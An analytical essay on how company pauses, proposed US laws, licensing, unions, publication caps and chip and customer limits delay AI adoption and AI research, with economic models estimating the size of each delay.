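In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early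 warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (also reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

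The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted better security for its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably behaves as intended. No incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

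Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones. It can keep using its older models in the meantime.

Competition is the obvious reason for a company not to stop for longer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, is more hopeful about a company acting alone, because it can define a pause around its own teams and projects, while a joint pause needs a definition that every company accepts. Irving would also let the company resume training if nobody followed, which limits how much it can lose. But a rival that knows the pause will end if nobody joins may find it more profitable to wait.

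Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially since the announcement included other plans, but it does not suggest that shareholders would veto a short delay.

### Why six weeks may become three days

Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, and thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

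The number is small mainly because the model assumes that research continues. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve existing models through post-training. In January they can start the delayed run with what they have learned. They lose the help the new AI model would have given them in the meantime, but they don't lose six weeks of work.

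A simple calculation, much cruder than the group's model, shows what matters. Suppose having the new model would make research r times as fast, and it arrives 42 days late. The company then needs

42 × (r − 1)/r

extra days to reach the same point. If the new model speeds up research by 6 percent, this is about 2.4 days. If it doubles the speed, the loss is 21 days. The estimate of 2 to 3 days is therefore believable if each new model helps research only a little more than the last one, and much too low if the next model is a large jump.

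The effect of delaying pretraining also depends on whether dangerous capabilities require new pretraining. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls it plausible that post-training alone could turn current pretrained models into an AI that matches the best human researchers. If new pretraining is needed, delaying it would hold back progress more directly.

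Repeated waits have a larger effect in the AI Futures Project's model because they interrupt the cycle each time a better AI model becomes available. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates for the longer waits generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

| Measure | What it postpones | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
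| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly behind. The two analyses broadly agree, but they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his medians come from wide distributions.

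Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate and wants the company to stop altogether. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough for AI to reach a critical level. A 14-day wait for each would delay progress by at most 84 days.

These estimates measure only how long the delays postpone capabilities. Anthropic said it wanted time to improve security and alignment, and it gets the full six weeks for that. How useful the time is depends on what the company does with it, which outsiders will find hard to judge.

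OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI behavior better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms while the limit holds. A company could then use those discoveries to catch up quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit ended. A company could also manipulate its perplexity score, so the agreement would need competent outside auditors.

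### Vetoes that governments might create

The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president on September 29, 2026, and the government has since set deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Auditors may find problems that managers missed or ignored, but under a voluntary accord managers still decide whether to act on them.

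Members of Congress have made three major proposals that would go further, but none had become law by December 4. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Power over models | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Government may block a dangerous model | No binding federal safety standards |
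| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The same, and developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Evaluations by the new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | The same as the FRONTIER Act, and government may limit how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for some unintended actions by models |

The MONITOR Act would change what happens when the regulator does nothing. If developers need approval, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, but if the regulator only has the power to block, the model can be released unless the regulator acts. Requiring approval resembles medical licensing and would probably delay more releases, including some harmless ones.

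Requiring approval before release would not necessarily affect research, however, because a company could keep a model to itself and use it to build the next one. Customers would wait while the laboratory continued its research, which is nearly the opposite of what someone worried about self-improving AI would want. The SAFE AI Act's limit on capability growth addresses that concern more directly.

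Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, through a defined administrative process. He also proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The agency would then decide when laboratories may use their own models for research, which no outside body does now. Lifland agrees that the government should have the power to block, but expects its decisions to be contested because nobody can yet measure the risks reliably.

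An agency would first have to know what was happening inside the companies. Nobody outside a laboratory can see which model wrote its training code, whereas robotaxis operate in public view. METR had eleven weeks inside Anthropic but could not publish most of its best evidence. Government evaluators with a legal right to information would be in a stronger position, though they might have to keep much of it secret too.

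The timetable is another problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would not start until December 2028. If Anthropic kept up the pace METR estimated, it would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in about three years at its earlier pace.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. In principle, a state with a large laboratory could then create its own veto, though a company might move some of its work elsewhere.

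An American veto would also not bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He favors pausing research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

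People who favor slowing AI have not agreed on how to do it. Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that policymakers may adopt a flawed method if nobody has prepared a better one. The railroad firemen's dispute fits his warning, since Congress settled it only when a strike was about to begin. A government that acts after a serious AI accident may have even less time to choose a method.

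### Scientific gatekeepers

Scientific journals, conferences and archives can also refuse work, and AI has made them more restrictive. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, the archive where many scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope."

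Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4 percent more than the month before, while doubling in two years takes average monthly growth of about 3 percent. The total might have grown faster without the limit. But most scientists do not finish more than two papers a month, and if the limit counts only the person who submits, coauthors can take turns.

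STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited authors to five submissions each for 2027. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but their submissions must be public, carry their names, and include a video in which one of them explains the work. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as each of the previous two conferences received.

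Both limits apply after the discovery has been made. A scientist who finishes three papers in October can post two and hold the third until November. Someone who finishes three every month would fall 12 papers behind each year and would have to combine some, drop the weakest or post them elsewhere. ArXiv's moderators may want scientists to combine thin papers.

Delayed publication can still slow discoveries by other people, who cannot build on a result they have not seen. But the limit could also speed up discovery, because large numbers of weak papers make the good ones harder to find and check. We cannot tell from the October totals which effect is larger. That would require comparing how quickly researchers found and used important results before and after the limit.

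These limits affect AI companies less than they affect university scientists. Pachocki published his perplexity data on OpenAI's website, and METR published its assessment on its own site. The companies also keep many of their most useful findings private. Anthropic's researchers can use a better training method the day they discover it, and the redactions in METR's assessment helped keep such methods from competitors.

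## What the cases share and where they differ

Boards, unions, payers and permit offices all slow AI by withholding consent, but they withhold it from different things and for very different lengths of time. The table shows where each case stood in early December 2026. It includes AT&T and the AI laboratories as cases without an outside veto.

| Case | Instrument | Who holds it | What it blocks | Delay so far | Way around it |
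|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroad firemen | Union contract, full-crew laws | Firemen's union, state legislatures | Running diesels without a fireman | 26 years | Arbitration ordered by Congress |
| Telephone operators | None | AT&T's own managers | Nothing | Nearly 60 years from first dial service to last manual exchange, without a veto | None needed |
| Track inspection | Safety rule | Federal Railroad Administration | Fewer visual inspections | About 7 years from first trials to general waiver | Waiver |
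| East and Gulf Coast docks | Union contract | Dockworkers' union | Fully automated equipment, remote ship-to-shore cranes | 21 months under a contract that runs to 2030 | Yard cranes with an operator |
| Film and television | Union contracts | Writers' and actors' unions | Some AI uses without consent or pay | 3 years | Producers outside the contracts |
| Robotaxis in New York | Traffic law | State legislature | Rides without a driver | Over 9 months since the governor dropped a pilot plan | Other states |
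| AI prescriptions | Medical license | State legislatures and licensing agencies | Prescribing by software | Continuing in most states | Regulatory sandbox |
| Medical AI | Payment codes and rates | Medicare, with advice from the AMA | Revenue for those who use it | Almost 4 years for eye screening | Tools that pay for themselves |
| Legal advice | Ban on unlicensed practice | Courts, bars and prosecutors | Legal services sold by software companies | Continuing for legal products, none for general chatbots | General-purpose chatbots |
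| Data centers | Permits | Local governments, state agencies | Particular sites | About 8 weeks in Texas; some pauses run into 2027 | Another county |
| Advanced chips | Export license | US Commerce Department | Supply to Chinese companies | 4 years for exports, 2 weeks for remote access | Renting abroad until November; now smuggling or Chinese chips |
| AI research | None from outside | Each company's managers | One company's next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks, by its own choice | Other research continues |

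These delays are only roughly comparable. The firemen's delay is measured from a contract and the eye-screening delay from an FDA decision, and most of the current disputes are unresolved. But in nearly every case the technology stays in use somewhere, and the veto blocks a saving, a sale or a site.

### Ways around a veto

A company loses little by moving to a permissive place if its customers don't care where the work happens. A data center can serve Chicago from another state. A robotaxi company can also move, but its cars in Phoenix can't carry passengers in Brooklyn, so the local veto still achieves what its supporters want.

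Having a licensed person sign the result satisfies most licensing laws, and the cost depends on how much work the signature requires. Suppose a professional charges $50 for a task that software can do for $1. If checking the software's work takes a fifth of the professional's time, the total is $11, a saving of 78 percent. If the professional has to repeat the whole task, the total is $51 and the software saves nothing. The signature is a small burden while the software is poor but becomes the bottleneck once the software is good. In the first case, even free software could not bring the price below $10, and the profession could not handle more than five times as many tasks as before without more members or longer hours.

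Selling a general-purpose product gets around bans on advice, because the seller never has to claim to offer a professional service. It does not work where somebody else has to recognize a credential. A chatbot can tell a patient which drug to take, but a pharmacist still needs a prescription, and a court will not let the chatbot argue a case. Selling the product this way also leaves no professional responsible for mistakes.

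A state can suspend a rule that blocks AI deployment, as Utah did for AI prescriptions. This is quick only where an agency already has the power to do it, and the state can end the suspension just as quickly. Employers can also pay veto holders for their consent, as West Coast ports did in 1960, if the veto holders have something to give up in exchange and can trust the employers to pay.

### Which vetoes hold best

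The firemen's contract lasted longest. Of the current cases, the dockworkers' ban, New York's driver requirement and most states' prescribing rules look firm. The ban on unlicensed legal practice has done little to stop chatbots, and local moratoriums have delayed few data centers.

A fixed location explains part of this. Ships have to dock at a port and taxis have to pick up passengers where they are, whereas a film can come from anywhere. But railroad track can't move either, and the safety regulator still relaxed its inspection rule. The chip rule applies to data centers anywhere in the world. Location seems to matter mainly because it can leave a company with no substitute outside the veto holder's control.

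A single large buyer has a weaker kind of veto. Medicare's rates can make a product unprofitable, but AI scribes spread without a billing code because doctors and hospitals thought they were worth the money. A dominant buyer can also end the delay everywhere with one decision, while fifty licensing boards would each have to make their own.

Visible harm seems to explain when restrictions begin better than it explains how long they last. California stopped Waymo's freeway rides after specific incidents, and the first halt ended within months. New York has kept robotaxis out altogether, even though it has had no accident of its own.

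Concentrated job losses give people a reason to seek a veto but do not supply one. AT&T's operators could not stop the machines that replaced them, and taxi drivers in Phoenix had as much to lose as drivers in New York. Immergut's veto points fit these cases better. The firmest vetoes are already written into a law or contract and cover work that has to pass through something the veto holder can watch, such as a port, a pharmacy or a street. However, a dozen disputes are too few to rule out other explanations.

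### Call centers: work with few vetoes

Answering customers' calls generally requires no license, the companies that buy the service need no insurer's approval, and the calls can go to almost any country. If vetoes were the main thing slowing AI deployment, call center employment should be falling quickly.

Worldwide call center employment is shrinking slowly. It is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, a decline of roughly 2 percent a year, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. In the company's quarterly data, which go back to 2009, headcount had never fallen year over year until the last eight quarters. It fell in all eight, most steeply in the latest. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call centers grew in step with other office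 work before ChatGPT and then fell behind it, so a general slump in office jobs is a less likely cause.

The Philippine industry reports the opposite. Its contact centers and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a column by an economist. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, attributes the total to an industry association, which has an interest in reporting growth. Both sets of figures can be right. The Philippine count covers one country, includes work other than calls and stops at 2025, and jobs may have moved there from richer countries even as the world total fell. The wider outsourcing industry has also cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. The Straits Times column treats the cut as partly a correction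 of ambitious expectations, and not in itself as proof that AI has eliminated jobs.

The same column cites a study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. If every center achieved that and the number of issues stayed the same, employers would need about 13 percent fewer workers, so even this modest use of AI either has not spread everywhere or has brought in more work. *Where will call center workers go*, a forum post, gives other reasons. It estimates that a call costs $2 to $10 when a person handles it and pennies when AI does, but argues that the technology was not ready, that customers strongly prefer people, and that some companies fired their staff only to rehire them. The first reason may already be out of date.

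American employment data suggest that the change begins with hiring. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2025, updated November 2026) compares occupations by how much more of their work AI became able to do. For each standard deviation of that increase, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent over three years. Most of the decline came from office support, especially customer service. Unemployment among young people who had held these jobs did not rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer newcomers and laid off few existing workers. The three economists do not claim that AI caused the decline.

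An occupation without vetoes can take years to shrink noticeably, so slow change in a licensed occupation is weak evidence that the license is slowing it.

### Licensing and AI use around the world

Licensing is at least as common in many other countries as in the United States. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, combined existing data with new surveys in countries such as Argentina, India, Mexico and South Africa. The typical country among the 44 they studied licenses about a quarter of its workers, and the share ranges from 14 percent in Denmark to 42.5 percent in India. Call centers grew in the Philippines even though it is among the most heavily licensed countries, with restrictions on many other jobs.

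Hartley and Kleiner estimate that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed ones, which gives licensed workers an income advantage to defend. Countries with more licensing also tend to be poorer, but Hartley and Kleiner do not claim that licensing is the cause. Their figures come from formal-sector workers who report needing a license, so a country that rarely enforces its licensing laws could show a high rate of licensing and still do little to stop AI.

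Surveys show that AI use varies widely by industry. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that, as of May 3, 2026, 19.8 percent of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. The results also depend heavily on whom a survey asks. The UK's Office for National Statistics cites a survey in which 43 percent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in early 2026, and another, of senior executives, that puts the share of American firms using AI at about 78 percent. Deeper use is less common. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score companies' annual filings and found that 21 percent used AI in production or had built it deeply into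 the business in 2025.

Licensing does not obviously explain which industries lead in AI use. Using Census data, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that professional, scientific and technical services, which includes law, accounting and engineering firms, is among the heaviest users. Finance also has many licensed workers, while retail has few. Professionals probably use AI heavily because they spend much of their time writing, searching and analyzing documents, which AI does well.

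### Does a license slow adoption?

No study has established whether licensed work adopts AI more slowly than unlicensed work with similar tasks. The best test would follow an occupation that some states license and others do not. Even that test might miss the effect if it relied on a survey of AI use, because a license stops others from offering AI in place of a lawyer or doctor but rarely stops the lawyer or doctor from using it as a tool. Bonney and colleagues found that two-thirds of firms that use AI use it only to assist with tasks, and that just 2 percent had cut employment.

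It is also hard to hold the type of task constant. Most measures of how exposed a job is to AI are based only on technical feasibility, not law, according to *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025). Dominski and colleagues built a measure that does include law, by lowering a job's score when a person keeps an advantage through "institutional or legal authority." Comparing licensed and unlicensed jobs with the same score on that measure could hide some of the effect of licensing, because the score already includes that effect.

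The closest evidence comes from Europe. *Artificial Intelligence: what drives adoption in EU countries?* (Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey, 2026) covers AI use in 24 industries across 15 countries from 2021 to 2025. To measure the effect of job protection, the paper multiplies the strictness of each country's hiring and firing rules by each industry's normal staff turnover, on the theory that such rules matter most where staff change often. When this measure was one standard deviation higher, the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI was about half a standard deviation lower. This fits what happened on the docks and railroads, where the rules protected jobs but did not ban the machines.

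Their evidence on licensing is less direct and doesn't isolate licensed work, because licensing is only one part of an index of rules that limit competition in energy, transport, communications, retail and professional services. The index measures how these rules affect the industries that buy from those sectors. Over the whole period, stricter rules were associated with slightly less AI use (−0.10 standard deviations). The estimate for 2025 alone was similar (−0.09) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, since it used a quarter as many observations.

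### How the comparison can mislead

News coverage favors open fights. It rarely reports some of the most effective vetoes, such as when a company drops a product after a warning from its lawyers, or cases where a board approves a tool without argument. This makes it hard to know whether the typical veto is stronger or weaker than the famous ones. American disputes are also overrepresented.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the veto. New York, for example, might have had no robotaxis this year even if the law had allowed them. The delays in the table are therefore closer to upper limits on what each veto caused, except where a rule discouraged companies from preparing at all.

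Ordinary organizational delay can look like a veto from outside. AT&T took six decades to convert its telephone network to dial, which would have looked like a veto if a union had happened to object. Companies seldom give the law as their main reason for not using AI. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, businesses that do not use AI most often say that they see no need for it or lack the skills. About 63 percent of North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI told the state's Department of Commerce that it did not apply to their operations. In Europe, Cette and colleagues found that unsuitable data, equipment and skills became more closely associated with low adoption over time, while legal and privacy worries became less so. Such answers may still conceal some vetoes, since a clinic that has never been free to let software prescribe might well report that AI does not apply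 to its work.

### What delay costs and buys

Slower adoption can help workers even if it saves no jobs in the end. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, presents a model that fixes the total amount of automation and changes only its speed. People who lose their jobs join a queue for retraining and new work. Let U be the number in the queue and Z the most that the system can place in a year, both as percentages of the workforce. Each year the system places

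Z × (1 − e^(−1.26U/Z)).

The figure 1.26 comes from American training records and implies an average wait of about nine and a half months when there is no congestion. The model's main assumption is that Z is 2.625 percent. With 1 percent of the workforce in the queue, the system then places about 1 percent of the workforce a year, and the average wait is a year. With 10 percent in the queue, it places only 2.6 percent a year, and the wait is nearly four years. A long queue and lower wages in the jobs that follow lead more people to leave the labor force, for example through early retirement or disability benefits.

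Levy Yeyati assumes that AI eventually automates 35 percent of work and has automated a tenth of that so far. Going from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years in the slow transition and 4.4 years in the fast one. The model sets the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force at 8 percent in the slow transition, based on a 2024 survey of Americans who had lost their jobs. In the fast transition, the share rises to 26 percent. Both transitions displace another 31.5 percent of the workforce, so about 2.5 percent of all workers leave the labor force in the slow transition and about 8.2 percent in the fast one.

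But the slow transition gives up about six years' worth of the full remaining productivity gain, before discounting. If that gain is 9.4 percent, the loss is more than half a year's output. Levy Yeyati finds the faster transition worthwhile only if the remaining gain is at least 7.2 percent, or 12 percent if time outside work has no value. Of the three estimates of the gain in the paper (1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent), only the highest meets the first threshold, and none meets the second.

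Employers may also move faster than is good for everyone else. At the peak of the slow transition, one more displaced worker makes the others in the queue wait longer, which costs them the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, none of which the employer pays.

The main weakness is that nobody has measured Z. If the system could place twice as many people, the 7.2 percent threshold would fall to 3.4 percent. It would fall to 3.8 percent if AI took over 25 percent of work instead of 35 percent. The two higher estimates of the gain rest on OECD work from 2024, before much of AI's recent progress, so both the true gain and the displacement may be larger.

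The model's slow transition is also smoother than one caused by vetoes would be. Vetoes protect some occupations from AI and leave others exposed, and if several vetoes ended at once, workers from all the occupations they had protected would join the queue at the same time. Licensing can also lengthen the queue. *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity* finds that it keeps both employed and jobless people out of new occupations. For example, a former call center worker who wants to become a dental hygienist has to satisfy the same kind of rule that protects hygienists from AI.

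Measures of earnings and output also omit deaths that a delayed technology would have prevented. Based on Doctronic's generous figures, difficulty getting prescriptions contributes to roughly 375 deaths a year in Utah. If AI renewals prevented a tenth of them, each year of delay would mean about 37 more deaths. Dangerous errors in the renewals could cancel that benefit, but a supervised trial may reveal them before the service grows. Delay is much easier to defend during such a trial than after it has produced good results.

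Workers can sometimes be protected without delaying the technology. In the survey behind the model, about 18 percent of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had left the labor force, compared with 4 percent of those under 35. A job guarantee for older workers, like the one the senior firemen received, would cover many of the people at greatest risk and let everyone else have the new machines sooner.

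## How much friction in adoption slows takeoff

Vetoes could prevent most of the growth an economy might get from AI and still delay AI research by only a few months. An economy needs health care, housing and transport as well as software, so a block in one sector limits the value of progress elsewhere. An AI company mainly needs chips, electricity, researchers and money, and medical boards have no veto over most of these.

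### Weak links and economic growth

Some economists call a bottleneck a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber O-ring seal failed in the cold. The post includes political and organizational change among the weak links that could limit growth from AI. A clinic that isn't allowed to use a machine for a task produces no more than it would without the machine.

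How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between products when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 0.5 and software becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to health care, people buy only about 5 percent more software relative to health care, so software's share of their spending falls.

Suppose AI can work freely in sectors that make up 70 percent of the economy, where output grows 30 percent a year. Rules keep it out of the other 30 percent, where output grows 2 percent. Let A and B be the output of the open and blocked sectors relative to the start, and σ the elasticity. Total output is

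Y = (0.7 × A^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.3 × B^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

With σ = 0.5, this simplifies to

Y = 1 ÷ (0.7/A + 0.3/B).

After ten years A is about 13.8 and B about 1.22, so output is 3.4 times its starting level, compared with 13.8 times if AI could have been used in every sector. Growth falls from about 21 percent a year to about 6 percent by year ten, although neither group of sectors slows down, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. The open sectors' products become so cheap that they account for only 17 percent of spending, which leaves most of the economy in the sectors that grow 2 percent a year.

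| Elasticity (σ) | Output after ten years | Growth rate at year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 times | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 times | 6% |
| 0.75 | 5.3 times | 15% |
| 1 | 6.7 times | 21% |
| 2 | 8.6 times | 26% |

At low elasticities, the blocked sectors matter more than the speed of AI progress. With σ = 0.5, doubling the open sectors' growth from 30 to 60 percent raises output in year ten from 3.4 to 4.0 times its starting level. Raising the blocked sectors' growth from 2 to 5 percent instead raises it to 4.3 times. Letting doctors and lawyers use AI as a tool might be enough to produce that increase in growth, even if the law still reserved the work for them.

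The example assumes a complete block on 30 percent of the economy, which is severe, since licensing covers the jobs of a little more than 20 percent of American workers and most of them are allowed to use AI. But it also assumes that the rest of the economy grows 30 percent a year, which would be extraordinary, since that includes farms, factories and construction.

The example also shows how vetoes can affect takeoff speed. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in one year, and fast otherwise. With the block, output takes four years and four months to double. If every veto ended in year ten and the blocked sectors caught up with the open ones by year 13, output would grow ninefold in three years. If that growth were steady, output would more than double each year without an earlier four-year doubling, so the takeoff would be fast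 by this definition. A long delay followed by a sudden release can therefore make economic change more abrupt, although a three-year catch-up is unlikely where it requires new buildings or newly trained staff, and vetoes rarely all end together.

### What Charles Jones's work adds

The economist Charles Jones has done much of the recent work on weak links and AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy. Output would rise by a factor of

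(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 percent. Cognitive work that a person could do remotely makes up perhaps a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of it would raise output by about 19 percent if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple output if σ is 0.75. The argument is therefore sensitive to σ, which economists estimate from past technologies, and AI may be easier to substitute for other inputs than those were.

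Their historical work includes something close to a universal veto, a scenario in which American businesses automate no further tasks after 1950 but machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. About 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 disappears in this scenario. Most of the benefit therefore came from moving machines into new tasks, which a license or a labor contract can prevent. The evidence is shaky because the two economists asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks had been automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines have improved hardly any faster than people, and most of the result goes away.

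Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with AI automating research as well as production. If machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950, annual growth rises only from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, which means the model no longer describes anything possible. This result requires machines to do every essential task. If people must always do the last 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

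A permanent veto could have the same effect as a task that machines can never do. In the slower simulation, the path with permanent human tasks looks the same as the others for the next 75 years, so growth figures from the 2030s might not show whether growth will eventually hit a limit. The effect of vetoes could show up sooner, because a veto can cover a task that software already does well, such as routine prescription renewals, whereas the 3 percent of tasks that stay human in the simulation are the hardest ones for machines.

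Others expect weak links to disappear faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come earlier than Jones considers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Both arguments depend on how fast AI moves into new work, so they are weaker to the extent that vetoes slow it down.

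Jones (2026) points out in the abstract of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks forward, because damaging a single link can do great harm. For example, a criminal can use AI to break into a bank's computers without first getting a license. In a society with many vetoes, the medical benefits of advanced AI could therefore arrive late even though its dangers are not delayed.

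### From lost customers to fewer computers

Adoption affects AI research mainly through money. Better models bring in revenue, which companies spend on chips to build still better models. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. A veto weakens the loop by taking away customers.

Suppose blocked uses leave a company with 30 percent less computing power than it would otherwise have. If its computing power grows fourfold a year, it still reaches any given level, but later by

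ln(1/0.7) ÷ ln 4 ≈ 0.26 years,

or about three months. The delay is short because a company that grows this quickly makes up the missing 30 percent in a single season. It also stays at three months however far ahead one looks, provided the growth rate does not change.

A fourfold rate matches the growth in OpenAI's computing power in 2024 and 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. Epoch's *Trends in AI* (updated on November 5, 2026) estimates that the computing power companies use to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The total computing power of all AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year. The table shows the delay at each rate, and what happens if losing customers also slows growth afterward.

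| Annual growth without the vetoes | Annual growth with them | Delay to a level otherwise due in 1 year | Delay to a level otherwise due in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5-fold | 2.7 months | 2.7 months |
| 5-fold | 4-fold | 5 months | 9 months |
| 4-fold | 4-fold | 3.1 months | 3.1 months |
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 7 months | 13 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5-fold | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |
| 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 10 months | 18 months |

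A one-time loss of computing power is much less serious than slower growth, which causes a delay that keeps getting longer. The fivefold rate is an average over six years, and Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025.

Computing power also affects how quickly researchers find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model much like Cotra's, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

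(research labor)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45.

With 30 percent less computing power, software progress is about 15 percent slower at any given time (0.7^0.45 ≈ 0.85). The lag never exceeds three months as long as computing power for research still grows fourfold a year. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's growing supply of computing power explains more of its recent acceleration than METR thought. If so, rules that limit chips would slow research more than METR's estimate implies, and rules that limit customers would slow it only if they led to fewer chips.

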